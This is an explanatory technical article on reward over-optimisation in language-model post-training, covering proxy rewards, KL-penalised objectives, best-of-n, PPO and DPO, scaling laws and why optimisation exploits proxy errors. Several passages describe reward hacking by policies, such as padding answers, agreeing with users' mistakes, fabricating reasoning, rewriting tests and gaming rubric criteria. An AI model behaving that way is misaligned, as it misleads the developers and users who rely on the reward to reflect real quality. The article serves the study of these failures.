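# Reward over-optimisation and the selection of training examples by confidence or ensemble agreement

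## What is a proxy reward, and what does it mean to over-optimise one?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then shape how it answers in a stage called post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a scoring system gives the response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ideally the reward would measure what people want from a response, but nobody can compute that for most requests, so training relies on a substitute score, called a proxy reward. The model being trained is called the policy, which mathematically is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

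Proxy rewards are used mainly because human judgement is expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), with figures for 2026, puts one human preference judgement at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by a strong language model. Expert judgement costs even more. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a legal brief. Training also requires many scores. The runs in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) needed scores for 16 responses to every prompt, over 600 training steps.

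Three kinds of proxy are in common use in 2026. A reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. It is trained on past human or machine judgements. A model judge is a general-purpose language model told to grade a response or pick the better of two. A rubric is a written list of criteria for one prompt. A model judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. Lambert gives an example rubric for a prompt asking for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten items include requirements that the answer contain exactly five artefacts, that each come from a different culture and period, and that the text be well organised.

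Rubrics have spread quickly because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer key. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though often only in part. For mathematics and code, developers can instead use automatic checks such as unit tests. These are also proxies, though narrower ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a program that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

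The source of the judgements affects the kind of error in the proxy. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while machine-made preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel out over many examples, but a bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, skews the judgements in the same direction every time.

### The training pipeline

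The classic procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating worked examples, then runs as follows.

1. The model produces two responses, a and b, to the same prompt.
2. A person, or a model judge, marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make a preference pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such pairs.
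4. An optimisation algorithm changes the policy so that its responses earn more from the reward model.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that turns comparisons into scores. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, while reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. During fitting, each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower, so fitting raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

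The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*). A reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward models that agree on every comparison may still assign quite different rewards. Because only the difference is meaningful, many methods treat it as a measure of confidence in a label.

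A fitted reward model predicts individual judgements only roughly. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of several sizes and tested them on unseen pairs of responses. At three billion parameters, the models picked the response that people preferred in 71% of pairs of summaries and 69% of pairs of assistant replies. Some of the mismatch probably comes from disagreement among the people who labelled the pairs, and some from errors in the reward models.

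### KL divergence and the penalised objective

If step 4 simply maximised the reward, the policy could drift anywhere, including into text unlike anything the reward model met during fitting. Developers therefore track how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model at the start of step 4. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], over responses y drawn from π.

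The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the trained policy always answers "yes". The policy is then twice as likely as the reference model to answer "yes", and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The value depends on the order of the two models. With the trained policy first, it is large when the policy favours responses that the reference model would almost never write.

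The usual training objective subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include such a penalty as of 2026. The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales them to sum to one. With β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds against a rival by e^10, about 22,000, even if that unit comes from an error in the reward model. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but, as Eisenstein and colleagues stress, it does not correct such errors. A developer would not want to forbid movement altogether, because the policy has to change to improve.

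### Ways to optimise against a proxy

The simplest method leaves the model's parameters alone. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Larger n means harder selection. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the original ones follows from a short argument. Rank all possible responses by reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1. An ordinary response has a uniformly distributed position, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density, taken over the selected responses, is

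KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this comes to about 1.8 nats, for n = 1,000 to about 5.9, and for n = 60,000 to about 10. Each further nat needs nearly three times as many samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which earlier papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice, which is typical of long answers. It can be much too high for short ones. For the "yes" or "no" model above, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

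Policy-gradient methods change the model itself. The policy generates responses, the proxy scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known version. It clips each update to limit how far a single batch of scores can shift the probabilities, and it trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Yang and colleagues used in their experiments, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and calculates how many standard deviations each response's reward is above or below the group's mean. After every update the policy generates new responses, so the proxy has to score text from a model that has changed since the proxy's training data was collected.

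Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on preference pairs. Liu, Fang and colleagues set out the derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). It runs the exact solution of the penalised objective backwards: if the ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), then the reward must equal β · log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

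−log σ( β · log [π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] − β · log [π(b | x)/π_ref(b | x)] ),

where a is the preferred response. The policy thus contains an implicit reward, namely how much more likely it makes a response than the reference model did, scaled by β. A reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 again corresponds to a factor of 22,000 in relative odds. Over a response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is a shift of only about 5% per token. DPO removes the reward model as a separate object, but the labels in the pairs still stand in for what people want, and Lambert notes that methods of this family remain prone to over-optimisation.

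### Over-optimisation, overfitting and reward hacking

Over-optimisation occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A proxy that exaggerates the policy's progress is not enough to show over-optimisation, because true quality may still be rising, only more slowly than the proxy suggests.

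To locate that point, researchers need a second score that they can treat as the truth, called the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, judged human labels too expensive in the quantities that careful measurement requires, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from three million to three billion parameters, on those labels. Because the large model could score any response at any stage, they could track both rewards together and see the gold reward rise and then fall. Later work on rubrics uses the same method with stronger judges. Yang and colleagues used a gold judge that costs 20 times as much per token as the judge in training, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes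 a panel of three frontier models that must all agree before a criterion counts as met. In all these designs, the gold reward also comes from models and may contain errors.

Overfitting looks similar to over-optimisation on a graph but has a different cause. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy, as Lambert explains, has become better at earning the proxy reward, and it will usually earn that reward on new prompts too. Because the fault is in the proxy itself, a developer who scores held-out prompts with the same proxy can detect overfitting but may miss over-optimisation entirely. Both problems can occur in the same system, since a reward model that has overfitted its preference pairs contains errors that the policy may later exploit.

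Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a policy reward it does not deserve. Wang and colleagues list padding answers, agreeing with the user's mistakes, fabricating chains of reasoning and, for models that write code, rewriting the tests. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a model judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise, and hacking occurs when training increases the bias instead of the true reward. A policy can learn to do this while its answers are still improving in other respects, so some reward hacking may be present well before over-optimisation begins.

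The literature uses these terms more loosely. Eisenstein and colleagues treat "reward hacking", "reward gaming" and "reward over-optimization" as names for one phenomenon. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking as an increase in the proxy that lowers the true objective, which is over-optimisation in the sense above.

### What an uncertainty signal can be used for

A reward model gives any text a score, however unusual the text, without indicating how reliable that score is. Many researchers have therefore proposed estimating reliability with a second number, such as the spread of scores across several reward models (an ensemble) or the size of the reward gap between two responses. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, covers applications that papers often conflate, although they act at different stages of training and on different data.

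One use of the uncertainty is to subtract some multiple of it from the reward during policy optimisation, so that a response earns full credit only when the reward estimate looks reliable. The current policy has just generated these responses, and no person has labelled them.

Another use is filtering examples that already have labels. Before fitting a reward model or training a policy, a developer keeps the pairs that look trustworthy and drops the others or gives them less weight. This changes how much each existing human judgement counts but adds no new ones.

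In active labelling, the signal ranks unlabelled examples, and the developer sends those expected to teach the most to a person or a stronger judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues, for example, study which of a model's outputs experts should label so that developers can correct a cheap judge before they optimise against it. When active labelling follows the common rule of seeking out uncertainty, it selects the doubtful examples that filtering would remove. If five reward models split three to two over a pair, a filter would discard it as unreliable, while active labelling would put it near the top of the list for a human decision.

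## How does true quality change as a proxy is optimised harder?

Filtering and active labelling change the data used to train a proxy, but the developer must still decide how hard to optimise against it. In most experiments, true quality rises at first and then falls as optimisation increases. Where it peaks depends on the proxy, the amount of preference data and the optimisation method, and researchers have formulas for some of these effects.

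### Measuring with a gold model

Drawing such a curve requires scoring the policy at many points during optimisation, for many different proxies. Human judgements are too noisy and too expensive for that. A win rate near 50% estimated from 2,500 judgements still has a standard error of one percentage point. People also disagree about which response is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and the researchers themselves agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a sample of pairs.

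The gold reward model of Gao and colleagues avoids both problems. The researchers used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to generate pairs of responses to instructions, and always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained their proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 as a test set. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. They set the initial policy's average reward to zero and the variance of the gold scores to one, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

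### The fitted curves

Their formulas measure optimisation by the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, which makes sense because each further improvement requires more nats than the last. If the rewards of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution, raising the average by s standard deviations takes at least s²/2 nats, so two standard deviations take at least 2 nats and four take at least 8. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the exact maximum gain for any reward distribution. It equals the penalty coefficient times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For normally distributed rewards, this maximum grows with √KL. For other well-behaved distributions, √KL growth is only an upper bound.

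That calculation concerns the reward that the policy is optimising. For the gold reward, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and a and b are positive constants, fitted separately for each method. Broadly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation.

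The peaks follow from setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0 gives d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. It falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Take a = 1 and b = 0.25, values invented for illustration:

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed (n) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 147 | 1.00 (peak) |
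| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these numbers, a developer who draws 22,000 samples ends up no better off than one who draws six.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. With the again invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36 and returns to zero at about 55 nats. The gain falls to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

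However, the effect of a given KL divergence depends on the optimisation method, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide for another. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to fall from it. Best-of-n only selects among responses from the initial policy, whereas PPO changes the policy step by step, and some of that change may not affect the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar difference in efficiency in 2026. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n with up to 10,000 samples came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it.

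### What moves the peak

The size of the proxy has a large effect on true quality. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from a lower b. Because the peak lies at exp(a/b − 1), a small change in b can move it a long way. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

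More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and a proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. The number of distinct comparisons mattered much more than the number of training steps. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward, whereas a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

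Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models were small by 2026 standards.

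Varying the coefficient of the KL penalty changed how far the policy eventually moved, but not the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, in that it could keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward but did not raise that peak. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen an improvement that was absent from the gold reward. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

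Their formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on new comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same throughout and the distances simply add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term, the benefit of relabelling, grows with the distance travelled but only logarithmically with the number of stages. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail when the stages become very short.

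### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO produces the same rise and fall in true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which train on the same kind of preference pairs but use different loss functions. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and seven values of the coefficient β. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-written one on 256 held-out posts. With that sample size, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the broad shape of the curves is more reliable than their details.

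Under all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β was small, which lets the policy move further, most runs did best after 25% of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and got worse over the rest of training, even though they saw each pair only once. The smallest model moved furthest and got worse almost immediately. The largest declined less, and under IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation.

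Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data are not enough to distinguish the two laws. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the usual training statistics do not show when the win rate peaks. For DPO and SLiC, both the training loss and the accuracy with which the policy's implicit reward ranked preference pairs had almost no relation to the win rate, so a developer has to judge generated responses to find out when to stop training.

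Even with an imperfect proxy, true quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n never lowers true quality when using it. Other proxies can make quality fall from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as n increases. Once the average has clearly passed a peak, drawing more samples will therefore not raise it again.

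### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation gains nothing more from the data. When K is the smaller, extra data doesn't help, because the policy isn't allowed to move far enough to exploit it.

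The law comes from a simplified model with a large stock of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is a candidate answer to any given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses a fixed set of M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the policy can depend on the resulting labels in any way. The upper limit on the policy's gain then has two parts.

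1. **The KL budget.** A policy that ignores the labels earns the average reward. A standard inequality from information theory implies that moving K nats away from it can raise the expected reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The tightest bound comes from t = √(2K)/σ and equals σ√(2K).
2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. About any other response the policy knows nothing, so choosing it yields only the average reward. The best the policy can do is pick the top response among those it has labels for, of which at most 2pM on average are candidates for the prompt. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean, which leads to a bound of σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

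Both bounds apply, so the lower one is the ceiling. To show that a policy can get close to it, Aouad and colleagues take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which requires about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. Choosing the highest-ranked candidate then gains about σ√(2·log(p√(2M))) when the KL budget is large enough. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large M this gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. A similar argument works for noisy labels.

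The researchers tested the part of the law about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest gold reward reached as the number of responses increased. With noise-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²). For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for growth with √M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the curve explained 95% to 96%.

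The experiment gives strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each fit used ten models and a free intercept, which the theory does not contain. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Larger datasets therefore also meant more varied prompts and more training steps. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning.

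The law implies that additional data helps little once a dataset is large. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises it by 10%. These figures leave out p. If only 1% of responses were candidates for a given prompt, the first factor would be 1.8 rather than 1.4. Real proxies may also fall well short of the ceiling when data is scarce, as the threshold of 2,000 comparisons suggests, so early additions can help more than the formula implies.

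By the same arithmetic, dropping half of 100,000 comparisons lowers the ceiling by about 3%, so a filter needs to improve the proxy only slightly to make up for the lost data. But the proof's upper bound covers every possible use of the M labels, including discarding some of them. A filter that relies only on those labels can therefore bring a proxy closer to the ceiling for the full dataset but cannot raise that ceiling. To exceed it, the developer needs new labels or information from elsewhere, such as a reward model trained on other data.

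The choice of pairs can matter more than their number. Suppose the M comparisons in the simplified model involved entirely separate pairs, instead of every pair within a small group. The labels would then show only that a response had beaten one rival, and the expected reward of such a winner is 0.56σ above average however large M becomes. The experiment did use separate pairs, but this limit does not apply to real reward models because they generalise from one response to another. The calculation still suggests that the value of a comparison depends on which other comparisons the dataset contains. Aouad and colleagues left to future work the case in which earlier labels guide the choice of later pairs.

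### When people are the judges

All these measurements treat a model's score as the true quality of an answer, but that score can be wrong. Gao and colleagues published an example in which a small proxy selected from increasingly many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples it selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 it selected a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000 it selected a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as a better answer than the sponge, though few people would agree.

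The researchers acknowledged that their design captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They also noted that reward models may be correlated. If the gold model shares an error with the proxy, a policy that exploits the error appears to improve on both scores.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared human and simulated judges. They trained reward models on preferences from crowdworkers, from a single GPT-4 prompt, and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose labels they reversed at random 25% of the time. They then optimised against each reward model with PPO, best-of-n and a method that fine-tunes on best-of-n outputs, and had the same type of judge evaluate the results. With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell. With the single GPT-4 prompt they did not fall,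 which would have suggested that it was safe to optimise for much longer. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did (65% against 66%).

Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels were part of the cause, because they make for a worse reward model. A held-out crowdworker judgement differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. Inconsistent labels cannot be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues found a hump with perfectly consistent ones. But noise also affects the resulting policy. According to human judges, the model before optimisation beat a reference model 44% of the time. PPO raised this to 55% with human labels and 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. With the noisy pool, the simulation that best reproduced the human curve, it ended at 43%.

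*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also reports this decline with human evaluators. Ordinary PPO had improved by step 79 and deteriorated severely by step 158, while its proxy reward rose throughout. Two checkpoints are too few to show when quality peaked.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, October 2026) presents a method for predicting, before any optimisation takes place, how human ratings will change. It shows that for small amounts of optimisation the gain in human ratings is approximately A√KL + B·KL, the same form as the best-of-n law. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human ratings. B describes how the curve bends, and is negative when the gains are starting to level off. Both can be estimated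 from a few hundred responses that several people have rated. On new items from summarisation, translation and story-writing datasets, the forecast was more accurate than one based on A alone. But Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a KL of 0.10 nats, which is well short of any likely peak, since even best-of-2 reaches about 0.19.

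## Why does optimisation find a proxy's errors?

In the gold-model experiments, gold reward first rises more slowly than proxy reward and then falls. Random scoring errors can explain the slow rise but not the fall, which requires large errors on responses that the initial policy rarely produces.

### Selecting for noise

Suppose that a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. A response with a high proxy reward is then probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. Gao and colleagues give a formula for its expected true reward. If the noise averages zero,

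E[true | proxy = s] = μ + (s − μ) · V / (V + N),

where μ is the average true reward, V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the noise. With equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 100 responses by proxy reward scores about 3.5 above average, half of it true quality and half luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates an item's value and the winner overpays.

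More noise makes the line less steep but never makes it slope downwards, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the decline they observed must have another source.

Errors that depend on quality do not produce the observed rise and fall either, as long as everything stays jointly normal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a covariance c between the true reward and the error. Under strong selection, the share of a proxy gain that is real becomes (V + c)/(V + N + 2c). They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which keeps this share positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. With V = 1, N = 4 and c = −1.5, true reward falls by 0.25 units for each extra unit of proxy reward, but it does so from the start. A jointly normal model always gives a straight line, so a rise followed by a fall requires the relationship between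 proxy and true reward to change as proxy reward increases.

The same analysis shows that, among responses above a high proxy threshold, the correlation between proxy and true reward shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even while the average true reward keeps growing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. A weak correlation among the top-scoring responses is therefore not enough to show that optimisation is doing harm.

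### Errors outside the training data

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call selection for noise "regressional" and describe three other effects. The most relevant here is the "extremal" effect, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

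For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and the added length does not improve them. Gao and colleagues expected such extremal errors to cause most of the decline in their experiments. They attribute the downward bend in their fitted curves, b, mostly to these errors, and interpret the smaller b of larger proxies as greater robustness. Their experiments did not test this interpretation separately.

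Length can also mislead in a way that Manheim and Garrabrant call "causal". Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to look much like noise in their data. In the remaining category, "adversarial", a policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do that, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

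The errors that policies find can be very simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Because apologies raised its reward, the policy kept producing them until training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Almost none of the increase in proxy reward reflected better answers, though true quality did not fall.

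*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of these errors to how reward models compute a score. The model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A hidden state with an unusually large norm (overall size) can therefore produce an extreme reward. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley-Terry training spreads these norms too widely, which makes the reward model less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. To discourage extreme rewards, they added a penalty that pushes the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. Policies trained against the resulting eight-billion-parameter reward models wrote 40% shorter answers and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark.

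### How a rare error takes over

A rare error can become common because the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each response by exp(proxy/L), where L is the penalty coefficient (β in the training objective).

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model writes a good one 49% of the time, an ordinary one 50% of the time and a flawed one 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The proxy scores the good and ordinary responses correctly but gives the flawed one 4.

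At L = 1, the weights are 0.49 · e = 1.33 for the good response, 0.50 for the ordinary one and 0.01 · e⁴ = 0.55 for the flawed one. They sum to 2.38, so the flawed response has a 23% share. The expected true reward is the share of good responses minus the share of flawed ones, or 0.56 − 0.23 = 0.33. Repeating the calculation for other penalties gives:

| L | Good | Ordinary | Flawed | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
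|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 58% | 36% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 56% | 21% | 23% | 1.48 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1% | 88% | 3.62 | −0.77 | 3.72 |

At first the policy gains mostly by writing good responses instead of ordinary ones. The flawed response becomes more common even faster, but it starts out so rare that it hardly affects the average. True reward peaks near L = 2.3 and is back at its starting value by about L = 1.3, while the proxy reward rises throughout.

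Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the exact loss from optimising a proxy instead of the true reward. The proxy is the true reward plus an error, so exp(proxy/L) equals exp(true/L) · exp(error/L). The policy trained on the proxy is therefore the ideal policy for the true reward, with each response reweighted by exp(error/L). In the example, the error of 5 on the flawed response multiplies its odds relative to the other responses by 12 at a penalty of L = 2, by 148 at L = 1 and by 22,000 at L = 0.5. Training on the true reward would have given expected true rewards of 0.61, 0.72 and 0.88 at the same penalties.

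Their result can be written as

loss = −Cov(true, exp(error/L) / E[exp(error/L)]),

where the covariance and the average are taken over responses from the ideal policy for the true reward. An error that is the same for every response cancels out. Independent errors cause no loss at a given L, though they do use up KL divergence. With equal normal variances, the policy reaches the same true reward as the ideal one but moves twice as many nats to get there. The loss arises when large positive errors fall on bad responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/L. That is true of the reweighting, but the loss itself can never exceed the range of the true reward, which is 2 in the example.

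They also proved that a small average error on the reference model's responses limits the loss, but the limit contains a factor that can be as large as exp(2M/L)/L, where M is the largest absolute reward. In the three-response example, the worst-case limit is about 7 at L = 2, well above any possible loss, and in the hundreds at L = 1. A proxy's accuracy on average therefore gives very little protection when the penalty is weak.

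The standard way of fitting reward models makes large errors more likely. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, a preference label records which response is better but not by how much. If everyone prefers one response, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens, but only slightly. Widening the gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007, so both values fit the data almost equally well. At L = 1, though, a reward increase of 5 multiplies a response's odds by 148.

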